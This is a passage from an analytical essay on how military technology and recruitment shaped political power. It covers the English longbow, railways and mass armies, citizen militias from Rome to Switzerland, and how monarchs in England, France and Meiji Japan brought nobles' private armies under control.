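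The weakest point in the theory is England's supposed stability. When the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) posted the abstract in *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision*, readers listed the barons' wars, the revolt against Edward II, the rising of 1381, Henry IV's seizure of the throne and the Wars of the Roses. Not all of these blog commenters had read the paper, but their list is accurate. The timing is also a problem, because Edward I had already taken more than 10,000 archers to Scotland in 1298, according to *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs*, and his son Edward II lost the throne in 1327. Allen and Leeson could reply that their period begins in 1332 and that only one English king, Richard II, lost his throne in the next century.

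The English also kept their archers after that stability had gone. The crown changed hands by force in 1461, 1470 and 1471, yet Edward IV took 11,451 men to France in 1475, and all but 1,278 of them were archers (Dan Spencer, *Change and Continuity in English Armies, 1453–1513*, 2025). The theory may still hold, because by then the population already knew how to shoot, and a king who gave up archers would only have left them to his rivals. But this suggests that the choice to rely on archers was hard to reverse.

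France and Scotland sometimes tried to train archers. In 1448 Charles VII ordered French parishes to supply trained men, the *francs archers*, in return for exemption from tax. He did this while still facing opposition that Andrew Green's *Resistance and Rebellion against King Charles VII of France (1422-1461)* describes as persistent and potent, including large rebellions. Scottish parliaments tried to make men practise archery in 1424, and in 1457 banned football and golf because they interfered with practice. These laws may have had little effect, but a king who feared trained archers as much as the theory implies would probably not have passed them.

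The French decision to keep the crossbow may also be less puzzling than it seems. The crossbow suited the defence of walls, and a new man could learn to use it in days. Kelly DeVries (2015), in *Technological Determinisms of Victory at the Battle of Agincourt*, argues that historians have too often attributed the English victory there in 1415 to weapons alone. If English victories owed much to terrain, discipline and French mistakes, the French gave up less by keeping the crossbow than Allen and Leeson suppose.

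### When politics chooses the weapon

Even if Allen and Leeson are wrong about France, their argument exposes a gap in Orwell's. Rulers decide which weapons to buy, whom to train and what to ban, but Orwell treats the dominant weapon as an outside force that shapes politics. If only secure rulers dare to arm their subjects, a correlation between cheap weapons and moderate government may reflect only the rulers' confidence.

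Rulers have made such choices about soldiers as well as weapons. Between the mid-thirteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries, Italian city-states replaced citizen armies with foreign mercenaries, although they knew how unreliable mercenaries could be (Leeson and Piano 2021, *The golden age of mercenaries*). Politics can also influence which weapons exist. *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* models war as a tournament between rulers, who get better at making weapons by using them. Gunpowder technology began in China and was available across Eurasia, so the paper attributes Europe's lead in it to political incentives and military conditions.

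Weapons still matter. A ruler can refuse a weapon only if he can manage without it, and a king surrounded by enemies may have to arm people he distrusts. This need is the W in the inequality, and when it is large enough, even an insecure ruler will take the risk. Isolating the effect of technology requires a change that was too useful for any great power to refuse.

### Railways, missiles and the mass army

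The railway was probably such a change. Before railways, armies mostly lived off the land they crossed. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Railways could supply millions of men, and the telegraph let generals command them. Onorato and colleagues argue that this made the mass army possible, and that the later ability to deliver explosives precisely from a distance made it less useful.

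Their data cover thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and include 443 country-years in which one of them was at war. They tested three possible turning points:

- 1789, when the French Revolution introduced the idea of the "nation in arms"
- 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in war
- 1970, roughly when modern cruise missiles became practical

The basic model is

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + β₁D1789ₜ + β₂D1859ₜ + β₃D1970ₜ + εᵢₜ

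Y is either the size of country i's army in year t or the share of its population serving. Each D is 0 before the date in its name and 1 from then on. The country fixed effect αᵢ removes permanent differences between countries, such as geography, so the model compares each country with itself at other times.

| Turning point | Change in army size | Change in share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | −24,000 (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |
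| 1859 | +2,031,000 | +2.1 points |
| 1970 | −1,166,000 | −2.0 points |

The changes add up, so the estimated share of the population serving after 1970 is almost back where it was before 1859.

The French Revolution had surprisingly little effect on mobilisation. France raised 732,000 men in 1794, about twice its largest army of the previous half-century, but that was 2.7 per cent of its people, and the share fell to 1.7 per cent the next year. In 1918 the French army was 6.6 times as large as in 1812, its Napoleonic peak. Nationalism may have had little effect on mobilisation without railways. Literacy, used as a rough measure of nationalism, had no clear link with mobilisation by itself, but had one in countries with extensive railways.

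Many things changed around 1859, so they added variables for the length of each country's railway track and whether it had cruise missiles. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after they controlled for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. The unexplained jump in army size after 1859 shrank from two million to about 219,000 and was no longer statistically significant. But the jump in the share of the population serving fell only from 2.1 to 1.2 percentage points and remained significant, so track length does not account for all of it.

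A state that planned to fight might have built railways for that purpose, so its desire for a large army would explain both the railways and the army. In response, Onorato and colleagues cite Dan Bogart's research on 1860–1912, which found that governments under military threat tended to nationalise their railways, and that nationalised systems usually grew more slowly. They also compared the British army with the navy, which railways could not carry into battle. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150 per cent and the army by 1,231 per cent, though the trench warfare of 1917 could explain some of that difference. In a wider sample of 60 countries since 1816, railways were also associated with larger armies, but their association with the share of people serving was not statistically significant in every model.

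The evidence on missiles is much weaker. Mobilisation did drop, but the cause is uncertain. There were few great-power wars after 1970, and nothing comparable to Bogart's work rules out a common cause. In the models with controls, having cruise missiles is associated with 3.3 to 3.7 million fewer soldiers, which is more than the average wartime army of the twentieth century. An effect that large suggests the variable is picking up other differences between the world wars and later conflicts. The link disappeared when both world wars were excluded, while the link with railways mostly survived. Nuclear weapons gave similar results to cruise missiles, so the data cannot show which of them mattered.

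Railways also changed who served. Several states had conscription long before 1789, but richer men could usually buy a substitute or claim an exemption. Onorato and colleagues found that states with longer railways were more likely to have universal conscription, which allowed neither, but not more likely to have conscription in general. Austria adopted universal conscription in 1868 and France adopted it permanently in 1905, although Prussia had done so before it had any railways. Democracies also mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their people than other states. Military service may have helped people win rights, as in the bargains between rulers and soldiers, but these figures are equally consistent with rights making people more willing to serve.

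Railways were very different from Orwell's cheap and simple weapon. They took huge amounts of capital, and governments could seize them in wartime, yet they made states depend on more ordinary people than ever before. Cruise missiles are also complex and expensive, but they do a job that once needed many soldiers. Price therefore seems a poor guide to a technology's political effect, and it is more useful to know whether the technology needs large numbers of people or replaces them.

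A technology that brings ordinary people into war can be followed by one that makes them less necessary. As early as the late 1970s, Soviet planners feared that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army across Europe. Britain had ended conscription in 1960, a decade before practical cruise missiles, and the United States ended it in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from the men who no longer had to serve. By that time the vote rested on parties, courts and elections that did not depend on the size of the army. Groups that had not yet won their rights when mass service ended had to win them without the leverage that military service had given others.

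## Citizen militias and why professionals replaced them

Conscripts had leverage over their rulers mainly while a war lasted. Republican writers, who wanted citizens to govern themselves, looked for more permanent leverage. They reasoned that if the citizens were the army in peace as well as in war, no ruler would have a separate force to use against them.

### The case for citizen soldiers

Niccolò Machiavelli organised a militia as an official of the Florentine republic and kept defending the idea after he lost his post. *The Prince*, written around 1513, calls mercenaries "useless and dangerous". It argues that nobody will die for a small wage, and that a mercenary captain will threaten his employer if he is able and ruin him if he is not. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice, but after defeating the Venetians in 1448 he joined them against Milan. *The Prince* considers troops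 borrowed from another ruler no better, since the borrower is ruined if they lose and at their mercy if they win.

A republic that sends its own citizens to war can recall a bad commander and use its laws to restrain a good one. Machiavelli thought it harder for one man to seize power in such a republic than in one that relied on foreign troops. Rome and Sparta had stayed armed and free for centuries, he wrote, and the Swiss were "completely armed and quite free". Arms protected the freedom of the Spartans and Swiss who had them, but Sparta's citizens lived off the labour of a much larger subject population, the helots, and the Swiss cantons also ruled districts whose people had no say in government.

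James Harrington argued in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) that an army, which he called "a beast that has a great belly", would obey whoever owned the land that fed it. In his view, a country will be an absolute monarchy if one man owns about three-quarters of the land. If the nobles own that much, the king must bargain with them, and if ownership is spread widely, the country will be a commonwealth. In trading cities such as Genoa, money could take the place of land. Harrington also quoted Francis Bacon's praise of laws that kept "the plow in the hand of the owners", because independent farmers made good soldiers. He thought that arms without property would not keep a people free for long, and he believed that the Roman republic was destroyed because the people had the arms but the nobles came to own most of the land.

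The English had their own reasons to fear a permanent army. Oliver Cromwell's soldiers drove out Parliament in 1653, and James II enlarged his army in peacetime. The Bill of Rights of 1689 banned keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The jurist William Blackstone wanted soldiers to enlist for short terms and live among the people, with no barracks. An eighteenth-century critic complained that English soldiers enlisted for life and that barracks were common. The complaint is reprinted in *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 12*, a collection of texts on the American Congress's power to raise armies.

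Americans inherited this fear. In March 1783, anonymous letters to unpaid officers at Newburgh, New York, threatened that the army would refuse to disband, and George Washington had to dissuade them. Congress then disbanded the army and eventually replaced it with a single regiment of 700 men, as Bret Devereaux recounts in *The American Civil-Military Relationship* (2025).

The Constitution of 1787 allowed Congress to raise a larger army, and its supporters had to explain why this was safe. James Madison, in *The Federalist 46* (1788), estimated that the country could support at most 25,000 to 30,000 regular soldiers. Nearly half a million armed militiamen would oppose them, or 16 to 20 for each regular. Madison also relied on organisation, since elected state governments would appoint the militia's officers and coordinate the resistance. He was not certain that Europeans could overthrow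 their kings with arms alone, but he was sure they could if they also had local governments of this kind.

Madison's calculation assumes that all the militiamen would turn out, and on the same side. He also says little about their training. In *The Federalist Papers No. 29*, Alexander Hamilton argued that drilling the whole people properly would cost nearly as much in lost labour as the civil governments of all the states, and that the public would not put up with it for long. He proposed to assemble most men once or twice a year, chiefly to check that they had weapons, and to train a smaller "select corps" well enough to face regular troops. This plan is more realistic than Madison's half a million men, but it relies on a trained minority, rather than the people at large, to check the government. In *Federalist No. 28*, Hamilton also expected the militia to put down local risings, so the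 men who were supposed to resist a tyrannical government would also have to defend a legitimate one.

### Adam Smith's case for a standing army

Adam Smith argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a militia would lose to a well-trained standing army. Part of his argument was economic. A farmer can fight between sowing and harvest without losing much, because his crops grow while he is away, but a weaver or a smith earns nothing once he leaves his workshop. In the small farming states of ancient Greece, a quarter or a fifth of the people could go to war. Smith put the limit in the Europe of his day at one in a hundred, the proportion Madison later used.

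War had also become harder to learn. Firearms made individual skill less important, but soldiers now had to keep order and obey commands amid noise, smoke and sudden death. Smith believed soldiers learned this obedience by living under their officers every day, and that weekly or monthly drill could not teach it.

Smith also saw that a man who trained on his own initiative would be acting against his own interest. Suppose a course of drill costs a weaver 10 shillings in earnings and is worth 1,000 shillings to his town of 2,000 people. His own share of the gain is only half a shilling, so he stays at his loom and hopes that others will drill. Economists now call this problem free-riding. Smith thought only the state could solve it, either by forcing citizens to train or by paying some of them to be soldiers full-time.

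Adam Smith thought history showed the "irresistible superiority" of standing armies. Philip of Macedon's veterans beat the militias of the Greek cities, and Hannibal's beat the Romans until years of war had made the Romans veterans too. But Smith also held that a militia which serves for several campaigns "becomes in every respect a standing army". This makes his claim hard to refute, because a militia that keeps winning soon counts as a standing army. He also classed the Burgundians defeated by the Swiss in the 1470s as a militia, although their duke had permanent companies of paid troops.

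Smith took the danger to liberty seriously. In *Of Arms*, part of his earlier lectures, he said that a standing army generally sides with the king who pays it, and that a proper militia would not. In *The Wealth of Nations* he conceded that the armies of Caesar and Cromwell had turned on their own governments. But he thought an army was safe if the sovereign commanded it and the leading landowners were its officers, since they had the most to lose if the constitution fell. A ruler with such an army might even tolerate more criticism, because a riot could not bring him down. This safeguard would mainly reassure people who were content to be governed by landowners. Smith also wanted ordinary citizens to keep a "martial spirit", partly so that they could obstruct the army if anyone turned it against the constitution. His disagreement with Madison was more about whether a militia could defeat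 a standing army than about liberty.

### Rome and the length of its wars

The early Roman republic called up citizens who owned enough property to arm themselves. They usually fought in summer and then went home. According to Roman tradition, the state began to pay them during the long siege of Veii, around 400 BC. Overseas conquest later kept them away for much longer. From the early second century BC Rome stationed legions in Spain, where a man might serve for six years while his family ran the farm. The state seems to have lowered the property requirement more than once, and in 107 BC the general Marius enlisted volunteers who had no property.

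Historians once thought a professional army replaced Rome's militia under Marius, but many now see a slower change, since Rome went on conscripting men after him. By the first century BC, though, many soldiers had no farm to return to, and the Senate had no regular system for giving veterans land, so they depended on their general to get it. The Senate also extended generals' commands as the wars moved further from Rome, so soldiers spent years under one man. In 88 BC, when Sulla's rivals tried to give his command to Marius, Sulla led his legions against the city. Nearly all his senior officers deserted him, but the soldiers followed. Caesar's men followed him into Italy in 49 BC.

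These soldiers were Roman citizens, which is a problem for Machiavelli's argument, because citizenship did not stop them from attacking the republic once their livelihood depended on a general. Harrington's theory explains this better, although he was thinking mostly of landowners and these men were still hoping for land. Augustus, the first emperor, made the army permanent. By AD 6 legionaries served for 20 years and were then paid a bonus from a special treasury, which Augustus funded with taxes on inheritances and auctions. They now depended on the emperor for what generals had once promised them.

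Rome's leaders gave up the old levy because they wanted to fight wars that were too long and too far away for farmers to fight part-time, not because they feared armed farmers.

### Italian rulers who feared their own citizens

Leeson and Piano argue that Italian city-states replaced citizen soldiers with mercenaries because rulers feared being overthrown. Citizens would defend their home, but those who opposed the ruler could turn their weapons on him, as Florence's militia did in 1250. Mercenaries robbed and deserted their employers, but as foreigners they had little interest in who governed the city. Distance does not explain the change, since the city-states often fought neighbours a few days' march away.

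In their model, a ruler chooses the share of his army, c, that will be citizens. A fraction g of the citizens support him, w is his wealth, and v is the fraction of it that he would lose to an army made up entirely of mercenaries. He maximises

[1 − c(1 − g)] × w[1 − v(1 − c)]

The first bracket is his chance of staying in power, and the rest is the wealth he keeps if he does. Suppose v is 0.3, so that an army made up only of mercenaries leaves him with 70 per cent of his wealth and no risk of a coup. If 80 per cent of citizens support him, he does best with an army made up only of citizens. If half support him, he should hire only mercenaries. At 65 per cent, the best army is about a quarter citizens.

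Venice and Florence had similar wealth and institutions in the early thirteenth century, but only Venice remained stable. Venice went on relying mainly on its own citizens to fight for more than a century. In Florence, one faction after another took power by force, and by 1341, 98 per cent of the 2,040 cavalrymen it sent against Pisa were mercenaries. A more stable Florentine regime in the 1350s and 1360s brought some citizens back into the army.

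The strongest evidence is that each regime hired mercenaries in place of the soldiers it trusted less. The popular government of 1250–60 was supported by merchants and artisans, who fought on foot, and opposed by nobles, who fought on horseback. All the mercenaries in its 1260 campaign against Siena were cavalry. The faction that ruled in 1302 trusted the horsemen more, and all the mercenaries it sent against Pistoia were infantry. These are only two campaigns, but a general shortage of trained men is unlikely to explain why the two regimes hired opposite kinds of troops.

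The main rival explanation is opportunity cost, the earnings a man gave up by serving. Richer citizens lost more by leaving their businesses, and Hukill (2025), in *Fighting Businessmen*, argues that hired captains suited trading cities because they limited the damage to capital. Leeson and Piano object that Italian trade had been growing for some 200 years before Florence hired its first mercenaries, and that Venice gained more from trade than any other city yet kept its citizen soldiers. They also doubt that cities turned to mercenaries because citizens lacked skill, since two decades would have been enough to train citizens and the age of mercenaries lasted two centuries.

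Their model goes too far in assuming that mercenaries never seek power. Sforza, who had betrayed Milan, became its duke in 1450. Venice executed its captain Carmagnola in 1432 because, in Machiavelli's account, it no longer trusted him to win and did not dare to let him go. Distrust of citizens was also only one reason for hiring mercenaries. From the late fourteenth century, even stable Venice hired more outsiders because its campaigns became larger and longer, and it gave them pensions, land and sometimes citizenship. *The Cambridge History of War* (2020) treats the captains who settled into regular service with Italian states as forerunners of permanent armies.

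Machiavelli's militia broke before Spanish troops at Prato in 1512, and the Medici returned to power in Florence. A later Medici, Duke Cosimo I, built a much better militia once his dynasty was secure. Florence's most effective citizen soldiers in this period thus served a hereditary prince. Similarly, English kings could risk relying on the longbow when their rule was secure.

### From the American militia to the National Guard

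The Militia Act of 1792 required free, able-bodied white men aged 18 to 44 to enrol and to buy their own musket, bayonet and ammunition. Congress set no penalty for failing to comply and left enforcement to the states, which often did little. Free-riding was easy, and many men turned up without a working gun or not at all.

The War of 1812 against Britain tested the militia's fighting ability and the states' independence. At Queenston Heights in October 1812, New York militiamen refused to cross the river into Canada while the Americans on the other side were losing. In 1814 a force made up mostly of militia fled at Bladensburg, and the British burned Washington. Militiamen did much better at New Orleans in 1815, where they fought from behind earthworks alongside regulars. They could defend a fixed position, but they lacked the training to manoeuvre in the open, and many did not believe they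 had a duty to fight abroad.

The governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut opposed the war and refused to put their militias under federal command. Their refusal was probably the closest the country came to Madison's counterweight in its early decades. It limited what the federal government could do, though in a war Congress had lawfully declared.

Compulsory service declined in peacetime. A day's drill cost a labourer a day's pay, while a richer man could skip it and pay the fine, and voters came to resent the system. Massachusetts ended compulsory peacetime service in 1840, and other states followed. Volunteer companies took over, although in the South militiamen continued to police enslaved people. When the Civil War began in 1861, militia companies joined both sides, which Madison had not allowed for in his calculation. Federal law let Lincoln keep militiamen for only three months,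 so he soon had to call for volunteers who would serve for years.

After the war the states reorganised their volunteer companies as the National Guard, and they often used it against strikers. During the railway strike of 1877, many militiamen in Pittsburgh sympathised with the strikers and would not act against them. The state brought in troops from Philadelphia, 300 miles away, who fired on the crowd and killed about 20 people. The Pittsburgh militiamen's refusal supports Blackstone's advice that soldiers should live among the people, but the state could avoid that restraint by using troops from another city.

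The Militia Act of 1903 replaced the 1792 law and gave the National Guard federal money and weapons if its units met federal standards, including at least 24 drills and a five-day camp each year. Other able-bodied men became a "reserve militia" with almost no duties. The arrangement resembled Hamilton's select corps, except that the federal government now paid for it. A 1916 law required guardsmen to swear loyalty to the United States as well as to their state and made it easier for the president to take command of them.

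In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep Black pupils out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the same guardsmen and sent regular paratroopers, and the pupils entered under their protection. A state had threatened liberty and the federal government had defended it, the reverse of what Madison had assumed.

The United States has kept a large standing army since the Second World War without suffering a coup. Devereaux attributes this to an unwritten bargain in which officers stay out of domestic politics, politicians keep the army out of it, and the public holds soldiers in high regard. He says the bargain is fragile because it rests on norms. If he is right, this bargain, rather than the militia, has kept American soldiers obedient in modern times.

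### Why the Swiss militia survived

Most soldiers in the Swiss army are still part-time. Switzerland has found an answer to each of the problems that weakened militias elsewhere.

| Problem | Where it did most damage | Swiss answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | United States | About 18 weeks of basic training, then refresher courses |
| Long or distant wars | Rome | Neutrality and an army meant for home defence |
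| Lost earnings | United States | An insurance scheme that pays 80 per cent of lost earnings |
| Free-riding | United States | Compulsory service for men, and a tax of 3 per cent of income on most who do not serve |
| Rulers' distrust of armed citizens | Florence | Power shared among cantons and parties, with frequent referendums |

Most of these answers require a state that can tax, keep records and punish people who stay away. The wage insurance dates only from the Second World War, so it cannot explain how the militia lasted until then. In earlier centuries, Switzerland also benefited from the many Swiss men who served as mercenaries for foreign kings and came home with professional experience those kings had paid for.

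Luck also helped the Swiss militia survive. A French army overran Switzerland in early 1798, and the old confederation collapsed. In 1815 the great powers recognised Swiss neutrality, and the country has not fought a foreign war since. It mobilised more than 400,000 soldiers in 1940, about a tenth of its people, but Germany never invaded. The militia's survival does not refute Smith, because no professional army has attacked it for two centuries.

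Armed Swiss citizens have sometimes forced their governments to give way. In December 1830 several thousand countrymen, many of them armed, marched on Aarau and made the cantonal government agree to a new constitution. In 1839 a march on Zurich brought down the government there. Both governments were small and had few reliable troops. Resistance to the whole confederation was much less successful. When seven Catholic cantons formed a separate league, militias from the other cantons defeated them in 1847 in less than a month. The constitution of 1848 forbade the federal government to keep standing troops, but later reforms gave it control over the militia's training and equipment.

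Since then the Swiss militia has mostly served the state. The government called out tens of thousands of soldiers against a general strike in 1918, choosing many from rural areas where the strikers had little support. In Geneva in 1932, recruits obeyed an order to fire on an anti-fascist demonstration and killed 13 people. Many soldiers keep their rifles at home, but in 2007 the army stopped issuing ammunition for them to store there. The Swiss have influenced their army more by voting than by being armed. In 1895 they rejected a plan to put it fully under federal control, and in 1989 more than a third of those who voted wanted to abolish it.

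## How kings absorbed the private armies of nobles

Kings usually had more to fear from their nobles than from citizen militias. In fifteenth-century England a great lord could raise hundreds of armed men, most with closer ties to him than to the king. Historians call such a following a retinue or an affinity, and the system behind it "bastard feudalism". Charles Plummer coined the term in the nineteenth century because he thought the system was a corrupt imitation of the older practice of rewarding service with land.

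Lords had limited land to give, so they came to reward retainers with money and favours instead. *The Legality of Bastard Feudalism* (McKelvie, 2012) describes how a retainer might fight for his lord, guard his house, run his estates or give him legal advice. In return he wore the lord's livery and received a fee or the promise of "good lordship", which could mean help in finding an official post or winning a lawsuit. When a lord used his men to sway a court, contemporaries called it maintenance.

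The written contracts normally put allegiance to the king first, but the lord was closer and often controlled the retainer's prospects. The lord's hold was far from complete, because many retainers were landowners with followers of their own. William Plumpton served the earls of Northumberland, while lesser men asked him for good lordship. Retinues were also expensive. By 1461 the earl of Northumberland was spending between a third and a half of his gross revenue on fees, though the earl of Oxford later spent only about a tenth.

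Kings put up with retinues because they could not govern without them. Richard Tregoys and his followers were notorious lawbreakers in the south-west of England until men with larger retinues arrested him. Retinues also helped to overthrow kings repeatedly between 1399 and 1485.

### Whether armed lords restrained kings

Desierto and Koyama (2026) argue in *Castles* that private castles were more than a sign of a weak state. In their model, medieval order rested on a coalition of a king and barons who each had their own wealth and soldiers, and a baron's most important resource was his castle. Their earlier *Feudal political economy* treats such coalitions as the result of a series of bargains, which the parties enforced peacefully or by fighting.

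Suppose a king has 1,000 knights and each of 20 barons has 100. No baron can defeat him alone, but any eleven together can if the others stand aside, so he needs at least ten who will not join a rising. He can win them over by respecting their property, or by letting them treat their tenants as they please, since the tenants do not affect the balance of forces.

In 1215 rebel barons made King John agree to Magna Carta, which allowed 25 of them to seize his castles if he broke it. Its main protections were for free men, which left out the many villeins (peasants bound to a lord's land). The pope annulled the charter within months, and later versions dropped the clause about the 25 barons.

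Even landowners could suffer when a lord was strong enough to ignore the courts. In 1469 the duke of Norfolk besieged Caister Castle, which he claimed from the Paston family, and took it after about five weeks. King Edward IV could have done little to help the Pastons, because another lord, the earl of Warwick, was holding him prisoner.

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) provides the broadest evidence that armed lords made government more stable. It compares how long rulers stayed in power in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were of similar length in the eighth century, but Christian kings later ruled longer than Muslim sultans, partly because they were less likely to be overthrown.

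A small change in that risk can matter a great deal. If d is a ruler's yearly chance of dying naturally and o his yearly chance of overthrow, and both stay constant, his average reign is roughly

1 / (d + o)

With d at 4 per cent and o at 6 per cent, he reigns for ten years on average. If o falls to 2 per cent, he reigns for nearly 17. These figures are only an illustration.

Blaydes and Chaney attribute the difference to how rulers recruited soldiers. European kings relied on landholders, who could bargain with them. Muslim sultans relied on mamluks, slave soldiers imported from non-Muslim lands, so local notables had much less to bargain with. Mamluks were also dangerous to their masters, and in Egypt they took the throne in 1250.

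The timing is a problem for this explanation. In the Broadstreet blog post *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*, Koyama, who admires the paper, puts the divergence in the tenth century. But he dates the massed charge of armoured horsemen, which Blaydes and Chaney link to the rise of the landed warrior, to the late eleventh or early twelfth. He also points out that rulers relied on levies of troops long before Charlemagne, whom Blaydes and Chaney credit with the change. Many medieval historians reject the word "feudalism". Elizabeth Brown complained in 1974 that it had too many definitions, and Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that later lawyers had invented much of the supposed law of lords and vassals.

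The difference in reigns does not depend on that word, but it could have other explanations, such as clearer rules of inheritance. A king may also have reigned for a long time because he was too strong to overthrow, rather than because his nobles restrained him. Blaydes and Chaney suggest that reliance on mamluks may explain why the Glorious Revolution, which brought the English crown under Parliament's control in 1688–89, happened in England and not in Egypt. By 1688, however, English nobles had lost their private armies, and the opponents of James II depended on a Dutch invasion. If armed lords contributed to that revolution, they did so mainly through the parliament they had helped establish centuries earlier.

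### Why war gave kings a reason to disarm their nobles

The American sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known explanation of how rulers ended the independence of armed lords. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he compared early states to protection rackets, because kings taxed their subjects for protection against dangers that the kings had often created. He divided their work into four activities:

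- war making, or defeating rivals abroad
- state making, or defeating rivals at home
- protection, or defeating the enemies of the ruler's supporters
- extraction, or collecting the means to do the other three

Kings needed money for war, and collecting it took officials and soldiers. An armed lord could keep the collectors out or take the revenue himself, so the king had a reason to disarm him. Once he had done so, the king could raise more tax and fight larger wars, which forced neighbouring rulers to do the same or risk conquest. Tilly did not think anyone had planned this, and he recognised that rulers often had to make concessions to the people they taxed. Elsewhere he counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

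His account explains why kings wanted to absorb private forces. Their methods varied a good deal, and English kings did it without a standing army.

### Fines and licences in England

From 1390 a series of English statutes allowed lords to give livery, and later fees, only to their family, household servants and legal advisers. The House of Commons pressed for the early laws, while Edward IV and Henry VII promoted the later ones. Enforcement was weak. McKelvie's later book, *Bastard Feudalism, English Society and the Law*, covers all 336 known cases of illegal livery and retaining over 130 years, fewer than three a year. In most of them the accused lords were gentry who had retained yeomen and other men of lower rank. Few people paid a fine, and many bought a pardon or ignored the charge.

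Henry VII used the laws more effectively. An act of 1504 set a fine of £5 a month for each man illegally retained. In 1507 the court of King's Bench fined George Neville, Lord Bergavenny, £70,650 for keeping 471 men in Kent for 30 months, far more than all his English estates were worth. Henry did not expect him to pay in full, but the debt gave the king power over him, and Henry barred him from Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Hampshire without royal permission. James Stanley, bishop of Ely, received a larger fine of £145,610.

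Henry VIII cancelled what remained of Bergavenny's fine. In 1512, while at war with France, he licensed Bergavenny to recruit as many men as possible in the same four counties. The crown therefore did not object to a lord having armed followers as long as the king decided which lord and when. Henry VII had likewise let Thomas Lovell, one of his officials, retain 1,365 men.

Later Tudor monarchs made this control more systematic. McKelvie (2024), in *Licenses to retain in Tudor England, 1541–1585*, rejects the old view that Henry VII set out to end noble retaining, and studies the licences that his successors granted to selected people. On a single day in April 1550, Edward VI's government licensed 31 men to keep about 2,340 extra retainers between them. No licence in the period allowed more than 200, when an English army abroad could number over 30,000, so the licences were little use for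 foreign war. The government wanted reliable men to put down revolts at home. This was close to Weber's monopoly of violence, since nobles could still keep armed followers, but only with the state's permission.

A licence allowed a man to recruit followers but did not guarantee their loyalty or his success. In the last months of Edward's life, his chief minister, the duke of Northumberland, had 15 more issued, mostly to royal servants and men close to his own family. He then tried to put Lady Jane Grey on the throne in place of Edward's sister Mary. Mary's supporters drew on older ties of kinship, neighbourhood and religion, and won within two weeks without a major battle.

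Elizabeth I issued 25 licences to keep retainers in 44 years, compared with 67 under Edward VI and 40 under Mary, whose reigns together lasted less than 12 years. Nobles still raised several thousand men for the northern rebellion of 1569, but they lost. Parliament repealed the retaining laws in 1628, apparently because retinues no longer worried anyone.

England had no large permanent army at the time, so military force is only part of the explanation. County militias under the crown's officers had taken over much of the raising of troops, and ambitious men looked to the court for offices. Adam Smith added an economic reason, arguing that a lord with a large income in grain and meat could do little with it except feed dependants, but preferred to spend it on himself once merchants offered him luxuries. Smith wrote that lords gave up the upkeep of a thousand men for a pair of diamond buckles.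 He exaggerated, but his explanation fits a country where retinues faded over more than a century.

### Paid companies and demolished castles in France

French kings relied much more on a permanent army. During the Hundred Years' War, bands of unpaid soldiers lived by plunder, and lords raised troops and taxes on their own account. In 1439 Charles VII forbade lords to raise either without his permission. Several great nobles, including his heir, rebelled the next year, and he defeated them. In 1445 he kept the best soldiers and dismissed the rest. He formed 15 companies of 100 "lances", each a group of about six men built around one armoured horseman, for a total of about 9,000 men.

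Charles paid the companies from the *taille*, a direct tax on peasants that he now collected every year without asking the Estates General, the national assembly. The nobles, his potential rivals, accepted this partly because most were exempt from the tax and some were paid to command the companies.

The companies did not end private war. In the religious wars of 1562–98, Catholic and Protestant nobles again raised their own armies. Artillery had made old castles less secure, but a lord could still use one as a base for a revolt. In 1626 Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister of Louis XIII, had the king order the demolition of fortresses that were not needed to defend the frontiers. Many people living nearby welcomed this, because garrisons tended to live at their expense.

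Demolition was not enough either. In 1648 a dispute over taxes between the crown and the high court of Paris grew into a series of revolts called the Fronde. Its most dangerous leader, the prince of Condé, had been the crown's most successful general. He governed provinces, had friends in royal regiments and had placed many followers in office. Royal appointments had given him much of what an earlier lord got from his own lands. He fought the king's army in 1651–52, lost, and then commanded troops for Spain until 1659.

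Louis XIV and his war ministers concluded that it mattered who controlled appointments. They tightened their hold on officers' commissions and promotions, kept provincial governors on short terms, and gave great nobles pensions and places at court. A nobleman who rebelled now risked losing his income as well as his life. Nobles still led the army, but they could no longer easily take some of its troops with them if they revolted.

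France fits Tilly's account better than England does, because war, taxes and a permanent army clearly grew together there and strengthened the crown. But the Fronde, which came close to breaking the crown's power, began as a revolt against taxes for a foreign war.

### Japan after 1868

Japan went through the same change in under a decade. In 1868 samurai from a few powerful domains, led by Satsuma and Choshu, overthrew the Tokugawa shogun, the country's military ruler, in the name of the Emperor Meiji. The new government had few troops of its own, while some 270 lords still had their own soldiers and revenues. In 1871 Satsuma, Choshu and Tosa lent it about 10,000 men as an imperial guard. Backed by this force, the government abolished all the domains that August and replaced them with prefectures run by governors it appointed.

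The lords did not fight. The government let them keep an income equal to a tenth of their domain's revenue and took over their debts, which were often heavy. It also took over the stipends of their samurai. Harrington's view that an army obeys whoever feeds it applies almost literally to the samurai, most of whom had lived on salaries in castle towns for generations. They were easier to absorb than nobles with estates, because whoever paid their stipends could also stop paying.

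Conscription began in 1873 and ended the samurai's special claim to military service. Some peasants rioted against the draft. In 1876 the government banned most samurai from wearing swords, which had set them apart from commoners since the sword hunt of 1588, and forced them to exchange their stipends for bonds that paid much less. The stipends had taken up roughly a third of government spending.

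In February 1877 Saigo Takamori, who had helped to lead the imperial guard in 1871, marched out of Satsuma with more than 10,000 former samurai. They besieged Kumamoto Castle for about 50 days but could not take it from a garrison of mostly conscripts. The government sent around 60,000 men against the rebels, and the war ended with Saigo's death in September. The government also recruited former samurai as police, so the war was not simply a victory of commoners over samurai. The government had railways, steamships, a telegraph and a steady supply of ammunition, while the rebels ran short of almost everything.

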